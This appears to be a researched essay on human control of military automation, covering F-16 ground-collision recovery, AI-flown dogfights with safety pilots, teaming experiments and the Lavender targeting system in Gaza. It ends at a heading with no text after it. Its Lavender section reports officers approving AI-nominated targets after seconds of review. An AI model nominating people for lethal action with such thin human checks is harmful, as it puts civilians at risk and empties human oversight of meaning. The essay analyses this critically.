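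The prototype's test team flew more than 350 test manoeuvres in 29 flights in 1998. On the writer's demonstration flight, the test pilot flew between desert hills at about 200 feet and more than 520 knots without an unwanted recovery. He also simulated an unconscious pilot by relaxing his grip in a steep turn. The system took over when the aircraft was 55 degrees nose-down and levelled it out 280 feet above an artificial floor, which the team had set high for safety. The recoveries were rough, and one that the pilot triggered by hand sent a data cartridge through the cover of a map case and into the canopy.

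### The pilot's veto

In Patriot's automatic mode, the system acts and the operator can stop it, whereas an F-16's system takes control from a pilot who is already flying, and the pilot can then override it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* confirms that pilots can override the system, and they can also switch it off. In the prototype, the pilot could cancel a recovery with a switch at the base of the control stick or by pushing with 19 pounds (about 9 kilograms) of force.

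The test team had at first let the pilot override any part of the recovery, because pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft. Tests then showed that an input in the wrong direction for only 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The team therefore blocked the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery, but still let him pull up harder or cancel the recovery. At Nagoya, by contrast, the copilot and the autopilot had been able to work against each other.

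Letting the pilot override the recovery carries a risk, because a disoriented pilot who believes he is climbing may push the stick forward and cancel the recovery that would have saved him. Any design that gives the pilot final authority leaves him exposed to some of his own mistakes.

Even so, a veto suits this task much better than it suits a weapon. A Patriot operator may stay silent because he isn't paying attention, which is dangerous. An F-16 pilot who stays silent may be unconscious, which is when he most needs the recovery, and a system that waited for his approval would be useless to him. A missed pull-up kills the pilot, while a needless one might spoil an attack or expose a low-flying aircraft to enemy radar.

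Auto-GCAS can be at level 6 or level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, depending on whether its warning display is on. The display shows two chevrons on the transparent screen in front of the pilot. They move towards each other as the danger grows and meet when the recovery begins. In the prototype, they normally appeared five seconds before the recovery. This gives the pilot time to steer away or prepare to override, as at level 6. With the chevrons switched off, the system is at level 7, because the pilot learns of the recovery when it starts and can only abort it.

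Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, says the system prompts the pilot to evade and takes control only if he does not. The chevrons fit this description, but the prototype gave its spoken warning, "Fly-up! Fly-up!", only as the recovery began.

### Thirty years to reach the cockpit

Work on Auto-GCAS began in 1984, and the Air Force fielded it in 2014. NLR, the Dutch aerospace institute, attributes the delay partly to operational aircraft having too little data storage for terrain maps. It also reports that the money saved by losing fewer aircraft finally persuaded the Pentagon.

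Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some decision-makers still believed good pilots don't crash, and that combat equipment often got funding priority over safety equipment. Supporters therefore promoted Auto-GCAS as improving both combat capability and safety. In 2003 the defense secretary ordered the services to halve their accidents, and a later Pentagon study found that fighters could meet this goal only with an automatic system.

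In a count published in 2019 or later, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that the first save happened in Syria. SpaceDaily's *NASA-Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot In Fourth Confirmed Rescue* reports that the fourth happened in May 2016, when the system saved an unconscious F-16 pilot on a training exercise.

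Each of these credits depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the system. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious and harder when he was awake and might have pulled up himself, although the system acts so late that he would have had only a second or two to do so.

### Whether pilots trusted it

Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues studied whether pilots would accept a system that can take control of their aircraft. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to something else, in this case a machine. The aim was for pilots' trust to match what the system could do, since pilots who trust it too little may switch it off, and those who trust it too much may rely on it to fly more aggressively.

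Koltai and colleagues, who included Lyons, surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS. Eleven of them marked on a graph how their trust had changed. Most of the eleven had at first trusted the system less than it deserved. With experience, their trust rose close to the right level, though they remained slightly sceptical. Lyons and colleagues found that test pilots trusted the system mainly because it gave no false alarms. It also helped that the pilots knew how reliable the system was and that its recovery manoeuvre resembled the one pilots are taught.

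Niedober and colleagues put similar questions to 15 engineers who had worked on the system. Both groups named the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with for Auto-GCAS. Among the engineers, 80% chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person, as did 65% of the pilots. The pilots' answer is striking because their profession values being in control, but they had worked with the system for a median of 2.5 years.

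Their answers also revealed possible misuse. Three of the 15 pilots said having Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one said he was already more comfortable flying lower. Others thought their colleagues would benefit from the system but did not think they would need it themselves. The pilots disagreed about the chevrons, which help a pilot anticipate a recovery but also show him how much closer to the ground he can go. Pilots who test systems in development generally wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who test systems for operational use wanted them on.

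Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people involved in developing a system may judge it favorably. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, therefore interviewed F-16 pilots during Auto-GCAS's first years of service. The pilots generally liked the system and trusted it appropriately, and their trust came partly from the lives it had saved. When something went wrong, they tended to blame the hardware. The interviews also suggested that the chevrons could change how pilots flew on operations.

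All these findings are based on what pilots said. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to compare how low pilots fly with and without the chevrons, which would give much better evidence of whether the display encourages pilots to take risks.

### Inagaki's argument from rejected take-offs

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, made a more general case for letting a machine act without approval. One of his examples is an engine failure during an airliner's take-off run. The pilot must either brake or take off. Up to a certain speed the aircraft can still stop on the runway, and beyond that taking off is usually safer.

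Suppose this speed is 140 knots and the aircraft gains 4 knots every second. If an engine alarm sounds at 100 knots, the pilot has ten seconds to work out whether it is genuine, but if it sounds at 136 knots, he has only one. In the second case, a pilot who needs three seconds to decide would start to brake at 148 knots, when there may no longer be enough runway.

Inagaki used a probability model to argue that designers should neither automate this decision completely nor always leave it to the pilot. A pilot with plenty of time can recognise a false alarm or consider something the machine cannot detect, but if only one second is left, a machine that waits for his approval will brake too late.

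*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) lists three traditional ways to divide work between people and machines: give each function to whichever does it better, automate everything possible, or choose the cheapest arrangement. Engineers used the 1951 list for the first. All three methods settle the division in advance. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) argues that the division should instead change with the situation.

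In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) consider automation that can take over decisions in an emergency necessary for safety, but say it isn't obvious that people will accept it. The Auto-GCAS studies suggest that pilots can accept it, at least when the machine has one narrow job and they have seen it work. When authority moves back and forth, the pilot also has to keep track of whether they or the machine has control, and airline crews already had trouble knowing which mode their autopilot was in.

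A second objection is that a person who hands a task to a machine remains responsible for a safe outcome, as Pritchett argues in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*. Like Bainbridge, she also criticises designs that require a person to take over immediately in situations they have rarely practised. This is a serious objection to most supervisory control, but it applies less to Auto-GCAS, which takes control for a few seconds and does not need the pilot to monitor it.

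The machine may also be wrong. In the Swift Aire crash of 1979, an automatic device disabled a healthy engine. A shortage of time is a reason to let a machine act alone only if its information is good and a mistaken action does limited harm. Auto-GCAS meets both conditions fairly well, because it relies on a map of fixed terrain and a mistaken activation makes the aircraft climb. Patriot crews had just as little time in 2003, but the system's labels were unreliable and its mistakes killed people.

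### An AI pilot with people aboard

Auto-GCAS flies an F-16 for a few seconds at a time, whereas DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme let AI fly one through whole dogfights. The programme aimed to increase pilots' trust in autonomous aircraft. Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, considered dogfighting an important test of that trust because it is dangerous and among the hardest skills for a pilot to master.

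The programme began in simulation. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), AI agents flying simulated F-16s beat human pilots in all five fights. But the developers had not yet trained the agents to follow safety rules, including the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft.

DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how developers loaded their software into a real aircraft, the X-62A, in December 2022. The X-62A, also called VISTA, was an F-16 modified for research at Edwards Air Force Base in California. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot for two weeks. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such contests in the air.

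These flights returned to the usual arrangement of people monitoring a machine as it flew. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI using a control that was independent of it. According to Edwards Air Force Base, machine learning had previously been off limits because of the high risk and the lack of such independent control. The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights.

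That is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about performance or trust. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials described the results as impressive but withheld the win-loss record on national security grounds. The unused switch suggests the AI did nothing the safety pilots thought dangerous enough to stop. It does not show how much they trusted the AI, because they were there to watch it and could take over at any moment.

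In combat, pilots would have other work to do while the AI flew, and their trust in it would affect how often they checked it. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) examines how to adjust fighter pilots' attention to the automation, and their trust in it, without adding much to their workload.

### Uncrewed wingmen

The Air Force wanted the X-62A tests to inform its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that would accompany crewed fighters. In April 2024 it expected to field more than a thousand of the uncrewed jets in the next decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

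A fighter pilot would have less control over such a wingman than the safety pilots had over the X-62A. The safety pilots sat in the aircraft, could feel what it was doing, and could fly it themselves after disengaging the AI. A wingman has nobody aboard, so an order to stop has to reach it by radio, which an enemy may jam, and software still has to fly the aircraft afterwards. The fighter pilot can realistically reject a particular decision, such as an attack, but cannot take over the flying as a safety pilot could.

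A pilot with only a veto over attacks would also be unable to stop one if the radio link were lost, as with the undersea vehicle in the 1978 report. The decision would stay with the pilot only if the aircraft needed approval before attacking. How much human judgement an attack requires is a matter for the rules on autonomous weapons.

The pilot also has his own fighter to fly, so he cannot check everything his drone wingmen do, and it helps if he can tell which ones need watching. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports a later study by Lyons and colleagues in which fighter pilots distinguished reliable drones from an unreliable one. A bad experience with one drone did not reduce their trust in the others, though Lyons cautioned that other researchers need to repeat the result.

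The unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload, and pilots who trusted the drones more reported less work. Some of that reduction may be justified, since a reliable drone needs less checking, but some may reflect the kind of complacency seen in the 1993 gauge experiment.

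## From supervising machines to teaming with them

A pilot who cannot watch all his drone wingmen needs to know in advance what they will do on their own. Designers faced a similar problem within a single cockpit in the 1980s, when they began planning software to help a busy pilot much as a second crew member might.

### Pilot's Associate and its successors

DARPA and the US Air Force jointly ran a programme called Pilot's Associate. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes a set of cooperating programs that helped pilots make decisions. One assessed the situation around the aircraft and another the state of the aircraft's own systems. Two more made plans, and a fifth handled communication with the pilot.

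These were expert systems, a kind of artificial intelligence that applies rules gathered from human specialists. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes the aim as improving pilots' situation awareness by helping them manage information and control the aircraft. DARPA also used the programme to test speech processing and parallel computing.

An autopilot holds the course or height that the pilot has set, whereas an associate has to estimate what the pilot is trying to do so that it can offer the right help at the right moment. The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, for helicopters, made such an estimate. According to *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, its other functions included choosing the pages and symbols on the displays, moving and zooming the map, and allocating tasks. This saves the crew work when the estimate is right, but when it is wrong, the display changes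 for no reason the crew can see, which is an automation surprise.

Britain's Ministry of Defence drew on the helicopter programme for the Cognitive Cockpit, its own three-year project at Farnborough. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, connects the project with an older idea for a "safety net" that would take control from an unconscious or disoriented pilot and return it when he recovered. Aircrew accepted that idea only cautiously, and overriding the pilot "proved hard to sell".

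The Cognitive Cockpit's solution was to get the pilot's permission before the flight. For each task, he chose how much the computer could do:

| Level | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, at call | Advises when asked | Asks for advice and acts |
| 2, advisory | Advises unasked | Accepts or ignores the advice, and acts |
| 3, in support | Advises, then acts if authorised | Authorises the action |
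| 4, direct support | Announces an action and carries it out | Can revoke the action |
| Automatic | Does the whole task | Can interrupt it |

Level 3 is an approval design and level 4 is a veto design. Taylor and colleagues call the pilot's choices contracts, a term that aircrew use in air defence. A contract can also state when the level may change. In their example, the computer automatically releases chaff, metallic strips that confuse enemy radar. If less than 30% of the chaff remains, the level can drop to a veto, to advice only, or to full pilot control.

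With a contract, the pilot consents to a rule instead of a particular action. He can consider the rule on the ground, which eases the time pressure that makes a veto hard to use. But he has to foresee the situations in which the rule will apply. He also has to remember in flight which level is in force, and Taylor and colleagues list mode confusion among the risks of automation.

Some changes of level depended on the pilot's condition. One program estimated his condition from his brain activity, heart rate, gaze and use of the controls. Another assessed the aircraft and its surroundings, and a third compared the results with the mission plan. If the pilot knew he was disoriented but could not overcome the disorientation, the computer would raise flight recovery to level 4 and act unless he revoked the action.

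Disorientation is most dangerous when the pilot does not notice it. Taylor and colleagues expected monitoring such a pilot to reveal little, because he would be relaxed, with normal heart rate and speech. The useful evidence would come from the aircraft's attitude and flight path, which Auto-GCAS uses without monitoring the pilot. The project demonstrated its software in March 2001 with a pilot who had to change route around a sudden threat, but its argument about preventing disorientation relied on an imagined mission worked through on paper.

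### What "teaming" adds to supervision

Researchers later called such arrangements human-autonomy teaming. *Humans and Autonomy*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), defines a team as two or more entities that share decisions and coordinate their tasks to reach common goals. Supervisory control had traditionally given people and machines separate functions. In a team, their tasks depend on each other, and either partner can initiate an action.

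An experiment with RoboLeader, a program that coordinates several robots for one operator, is an example of interdependent tasks. In the experiment, which Barnes, Chen and colleagues (2013) describe in *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments*, four simulated robots tried to trap a moving vehicle. The operator chose where the robots should end up, and RoboLeader calculated how to close the trap. This combination produced the correct solution 96% of the time, compared with 86% when the software did everything, though the difference was not statistically significant.

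Either the operator or the software can take the initiative. In another simulation, RoboLeader suggested a new route for a convoy after an unexpected event, without a request from the operator. For such suggestions to be useful, the software needs some representation of what the operator wants, and the operator needs to know which objective the software is pursuing. The "shared goal" is an objective that people have given the software.

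The partners in a human-machine team are not equals. In their 2017 report, Barnes and colleagues compare the software to a soldier under a commander, much as Sheridan compared supervisory control to the relationship between a boss and a subordinate. They want the person to have ultimate authority, but they would let software avoid a collision without asking. They also accept a missile defence that acts unless the operator overrides it before a time limit. A team can therefore require the person's approval for one decision, allow a veto over another, and leave a third entirely to the machine.

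Critics object to calling software a teammate. Ben Shneiderman, who argues that high automation and high human control are compatible, regards software as a tool that people should control. Unlike a human teammate, software can question an order or ask for help only in situations its designers prepared it for. A user who expects a "teammate" to warn of problems may assume all is well when it gives no warning, which is one form of automation bias. The term may also make it easier to blame a program for a decision that a person was responsible for.

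Defenders of teaming can cite Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, who argue that designers should start from how the person and machine depend on each other. This is good advice, but a designer can follow it without calling the machine a teammate. Barnes and colleagues go further, writing that teaming "implies a personal relationship between the agent and the human". Their own evidence showed that the machines were far from having one. In tests they report, speech software recognised 70% to 80% of commands to a small robot when its vocabulary was limited, but only about 5% when the vocabulary was much larger than the task needed.

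Language models have since removed much of that limitation, which makes the objection to the word more important, because people are more likely to expect the judgement of a colleague from a program that converses like one.

### Calling a play in IMPACT

The Pentagon funded a more practical version of teaming in IMPACT, a control station that all three services helped to develop. One operator uses it to defend a coastal base with unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. He gives orders by calling a "play", a prepared plan like those a sports team practises and then calls by name. Suppose that someone reports a suspicious boat near the shore:

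1. The operator calls a play to inspect that part of the shore.
2. The software chooses from the vehicles and sensors available and calculates routes for them.
3. It displays its preferred plan and the alternatives, with their trade-offs, such as fuel use against time of arrival.
4. The operator accepts the preferred plan, adjusts it or chooses another.
5. The vehicles carry out the plan while the software monitors their progress.

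The operator has the final say over the plan, so this is closer to approval than to a veto. Deciding on a plan takes less of the operator's time than steering each vehicle, which raises the fan-out. But one decision covers the choice of vehicles, sensors and routes, and an error in any of them may be as hard to see as the conflicts that airline pilots missed in Olson and Sarter's study.

IMPACT's designers added a task manager with one queue of jobs for the operator and another for the software. "Working agreements" specify in advance which jobs the software will take and under what conditions, much like the contracts in the Cognitive Cockpit. The task manager can also turn chat messages into jobs. This would have helped the operators in MAUVE, who had to remember which targets headquarters had cancelled by chat. But the software can misread a message, so the operator still needs to see the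 original.

*Interface Design for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles* (2017) found that people preferred IMPACT's interface to a simpler one and performed better with it. This result supports the interface as a whole, but it does not show whether teaming is better than supervision, because both interfaces were for supervising vehicles.

### Supervision and teaming on the same station

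An experiment completed in 2019 compared the two directly, using a base-defence station and a task manager of this kind. Twenty-four people each completed four 30-minute missions with a partner. In the supervisory arrangement, the operator directed how tasks were divided, while in the teaming arrangement, each partner had a role and took the tasks belonging to that role. Everyone tried both arrangements, in simpler and more complex missions. Some participants worked with a human partner throughout and others with an autonomous one.

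| Comparison | Team performance | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Teaming against supervision | Better on every measure with teaming | Lower workload with teaming |
| Human partner against autonomous partner | No difference found | More communication with the human partner, and higher ratings for trust and reliability |

The advantage seems to come from settling the roles in advance, probably because operators who do not have to assign each task have more time for their own. This does not require the software to resemble a person, and the participants evidently did not treat it as one, since they communicated with it less and trusted it less than they did a human partner.

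The experiment may have missed differences between the two kinds of partner, because it had only 24 people and each worked with only one kind. Performing well in these missions is also different from catching a partner's mistakes. A partner with a fixed role has less reason to look at the other's tasks, and in the 1993 gauge experiment people neglected the task they believed the machine was handling. A designer who wants the benefits of fixed roles therefore has to decide which of the software's tasks the operator should still check, and make those checks part of the operator's role.

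### When approval makes decisions worse

Human review of an automated decision can also do harm. In their 2013 review, Barnes and colleagues describe two experiments at the University of Central Florida with robots in a simulated town. In the first, people driving by hand detected and stopped for 37% of the objects that might matter, while the automation did so for 67%. People helped identify the objects, except when their workload was high. The automation was better at choosing the correct response under the rules of engagement, and people who overrode it could make the result worse.

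The second experiment compared approval, a veto and full automation when pedestrians crossed a robot's path. The software chose the correct response 60% or 90% of the time. With approval, the robot always stopped first and suggested a response, which the operator could accept or change.

The veto produced significantly more correct responses than either alternative. With it, operators corrected many of the software's errors when the software was unreliable, and lost little accuracy when it was reliable. Operators who had to approve every response changed correct ones more often. They trusted the approval requirement more than full automation, but performed worse with it.

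This result contradicts Ruff's first drone experiment, in which approval did best, and it reveals a drawback that the earlier calculation of approval and veto left out. Asking people for a decision seems to have encouraged them to change things here. The study measured how often the robot followed the correct rule, not how much harm each mistake would do, so it does not settle whether approval or veto is better for weapons. It does show that operators who are asked to approve proposals need grounds for judging which ones are good.

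### The three levels of transparency

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory tried to specify what the operator needs to see. Their model has three levels, one for each part of situation awareness. An invented proposal from a base-defence station illustrates it:

| Level | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the software plans to do | Send the patrol boat along the northern route |
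| 2 | Why it chose this | The boat is faster than the ground vehicle and has a better camera |
| 3 | What it predicts will happen, and how uncertain this is | The boat arrives in six minutes, but fog may hide the target |

Each level helps an operator find mistakes in a different way. At level 1, an operator who knows that the northern route is blocked can reject the plan. At level 2, he can notice that the software has left something out, such as an order to keep the boat in reserve. At level 3, he can object to a plan that looks sensible but will probably get the boat there too late.

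Explanations could also do harm by making every plan more persuasive. Suppose an operator accepts 80% of plans, whether good or bad, and a fluent explanation raises this to 90%. He accepts more of the good plans, but rejects only 10% of the bad ones instead of 20%. A test of explanations therefore has to measure correct acceptance and correct rejection separately.

Mercado and colleagues compared three levels of transparency using a simplified version of IMPACT, in an experiment that Barnes and colleagues summarise in their 2017 report. Each participant worked through 24 scenarios, eight at each level. The software recommended plan A and offered plan B as the alternative. Participants also received alerts, which supported plan A in 63% of the scenarios and plan B in the rest.

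| Measure | Effect of showing more than the plan |
|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | Improved |
| Correct rejection | Improved |
| Workload | No worse |
| Response time | No longer |
| Stated trust | Rose when predictions were added |

Participants wrongly accepted or rejected the software's preferred plan less often when they could see its reasons, so the explanations did more than persuade people to agree. The evidence on rejecting wrong plans is thinner, because at each level a participant saw only about three scenarios in which the preferred plan was wrong. The finding on response time is unusual, because earlier research had found that extra information slowed people down.

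The base version of level 3 combined predictions with information about uncertainty, so Stowers and colleagues separated the two in a follow-up experiment. Adding the uncertainty information improved performance, most clearly in rejecting wrong plans, and did not significantly raise stated trust. This is a good result, because operators can use a machine better without feeling more confident in it.

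Experiments with a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad gave less clear results. In one of them, predictions improved situation awareness and trust, but adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. In the convoy simulation with RoboLeader, short explanations reduced the number of wrong suggestions that operators accepted, but unnecessary detail made performance worse. The right amount of explanation seems to depend on the task and the display.

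Explanations also work best when the operator has something to compare them with. Mercado's participants had the alerts, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing. An explanation could have shown the crew that their IFF query repeated a test the computer had already made, but it could not have supplied the independent evidence they lacked.

Mark Draper of the Air Force Research Laboratory wanted machines to report how good their advice was as well as the reasons for it. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *DoD R&D Efforts in Ground-Control Systems* (2018), he called this "machine self-confidence". The display would show whether the software had all the information it needed, whether any was out of date, and how good the proposed solution was likely to be. This would be most useful for errors caused by missing or old data. Software with a wrong rule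 and complete data might still report high confidence, as Patriot could have done when the Tornado fit its overly broad criteria.

### Simulated partners and real crews

Much of the research on teaming has studied software partners that did not yet exist. In *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019), a person secretly played the part of the software in a drone crew, a method called "Wizard of Oz". Teams that performed poorly trusted the supposed software less than those that performed well. Poor results may have lowered trust, or low trust may have hurt teamwork. The method lets researchers study a capable partner before anyone can build one, but a hidden person makes human mistakes and can recover from a misunderstanding in ways that real software may not.

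In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues studied Army crews at Fort Carson in 2020 who operated crewed vehicles together with armed uncrewed ones. The researchers measured trust within the team as the crews fired live ammunition and did training exercises. This is much closer to military work than choosing between two plans on a screen, but gunnery scores and trust ratings do not show whether a crew would stop a vehicle that had selected the wrong target.

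*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) is a recent civilian experiment on when people intervene. Its 27 participants watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems, and could step in once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to head for. Everyone saw the same recording until they stepped in, so the researchers could compare when people acted. They used ten seconds after the robot became stuck as their reference point.

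The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the five with the most. Novices reacted to clear signs such as a robot stopping near a wall, while people who knew the robot gave it more time to free itself. The statistical test appears to treat all 108 runs as independent, although each person did four of them, so the difference is less certain than it looks.

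Waiting to intervene does little harm when a robot is stuck in a tunnel, but when the operator holds a veto over a weapon, waiting leads to the dilemma that Dekker and Woods described for air traffic controllers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that operators should be able to step in on their own initiative and that robots should also request help. Such requests would mean less watching for the operator, but only for problems that the robot's software can detect.

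## Officers who approve targets proposed by AI

Some armed forces now use software to propose targets, which officers then approve or reject. These officers are formally in the loop, because a strike needs their approval. But they judge cases that a machine has already labelled hostile, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

### From data to a strike

The process has roughly the same steps in each system:

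1. The system collects data, such as satellite images, drone video and phone records.
2. Software analyses the data. It may recognise a vehicle in an image, or score a person by their resemblance to known militants.
3. Cases that meet a set standard, such as a minimum score, become nominations.
4. An analyst checks the nomination, and someone estimates how many civilians an attack would harm.
5. An officer approves or rejects the strike.

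The minimum score for nominating a target matters as much as the officer's approval. Suppose 1,000 people score above 90 and the software correctly identifies 95% of them. Another 1,000 score between 80 and 90, and it correctly identifies 70% of those. Lowering the minimum from 90 to 80 doubles the list but raises the number of wrong nominations from 50 to 350. An officer who sees only names would not notice the change.

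### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. AI Incident Database's *'Lavender'* (2024) reproduces their investigation, which relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant and, at its peak, marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

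Lavender probably uses "positive unlabeled learning", according to Human Rights Watch (2024). This method starts with people whom the military already suspects of being militants and looks for similar features in everyone else. A book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit suggests possible features, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. But a militant's relative may share his contacts, and someone else may now have his old phone. The officers said Lavender had wrongly marked such people, as well as police and civil defence workers.

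According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's nominations about two weeks into the war and found 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer, called B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each alleged junior militant, just long enough to check that the target was a man.

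The army had in effect approved a rule instead of individual targets, much as pilots did with the "contracts" in Britain's Cognitive Cockpit. A sample can justify such a rule only while conditions stay the same. B. said that on days when targets ran out, officers attacked people with lower scores, for whom the 90% figure may not have held.

If 10% of 37,000 nominations were wrong, Lavender marked about 3,700 people by mistake. This is not an estimate of how many people Israel attacked by mistake, because the list changed with the minimum score and Israel did not attack everyone on it. Reviewing all 37,000 nominations would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each.

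Checking the target's sex could catch some errors, since the army assumed that the militants' armed wings had no women. If half of the people marked by mistake were women, the check would catch half of the mistakes. But it would miss every man marked by mistake, such as a militant's brother or a policeman. Confirming that a target was male gave officers hardly any evidence of whether he was a militant.

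Some of the officers defended this. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that in war there was no time to investigate every junior militant. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If so, even a perfect check of the target's identity would have left many civilians at risk.

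### What is known about Lavender

The Israeli military, the IDF, said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is a militant. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It also said officers assess the expected civilian harm for each target individually.

| Claim | The officers' account | The military's account | Independent evidence |
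|---|---|---|---|
| Software scores people as possible militants | Yes, from 1 to 100 | Denies it | An Israeli officer described such a tool in a 2023 lecture |
| Review took about 20 seconds | B.'s own practice | Analysts must examine each target independently | No public records |
| About 10% of nominations were wrong | An internal sample check | Gives no figure | No public data |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Yes, at its peak | Says the database is not a list of people eligible for attack | No public list |

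The lecture is the best evidence against the military's denial. The speaker, who led the signals intelligence unit's AI centre, said Israel had used machine learning to find "new terrorists" in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was Lavender or used the same technology. But the speaker also said people made the final decisions. The lecture came before the war, so it cannot show how carefully officers reviewed targets later.

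Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the Israeli military used its digital tools, or what other intelligence its officers combined with them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says nobody can fully check the reported claims without access to the military's systems.

Researchers also disagree about the 20 seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a later Washington Post report and think early accounts that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. This does not rule out B.'s account, because officers may spend only seconds on a case even without a time limit.

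The two sides are also partly talking about different things, since the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if units did not follow the directives, but checking this would require records of individual reviews.

### The aircraft-identification experiment

The officers' account describes what the army told them to do. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the study comparing Patriot and Aegis, worked with Michael Horowitz to find out how far people rely on AI when they are free to reject its advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), they surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples were urban.

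Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which the features were partly or fully hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

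Reliance on AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn measured background with an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. This rate peaked at 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI are overconfident about it, while those who know more see its limits.

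The differences are modest, and the results at the top of the scale are uncertain because few people can have had a very high score. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice might have been right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

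Horowitz and Kahn surveyed members of the public, who they argue are a reasonable substitute for the junior personnel who would identify aircraft. But a survey cannot reproduce the training, orders and responsibility for the result that military personnel have. The participants also gave their own answer before seeing the advice. An officer who receives the name of someone already marked as a militant has made no judgement of his own to compare with that label, so the experiment may understate how readily he would agree.

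Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were of a similar age and had attended university. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
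| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all AI rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all AI rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets' better results suggest that the public is a poor substitute for trained personnel. The researchers think military and AI training may explain the difference, but they did not test this. They adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but the cadets took the survey three years later and may have differed in other ways.

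The last row probably overstates how often people rejected good advice. The paper says that it counts only cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the analysis includes 516 cadet rounds, close to the 524 expected if it included every easy round with AI advice. If it did, a cadet whose first answer was right may have been counted as rejecting correct advice because he did not change his answer.

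Neither experiment tested whether people notice a target or a danger that the AI fails to report. Earlier experiments on automation bias found that training did not reduce how often people missed what the automation failed to report.

### Maven in the Iran war

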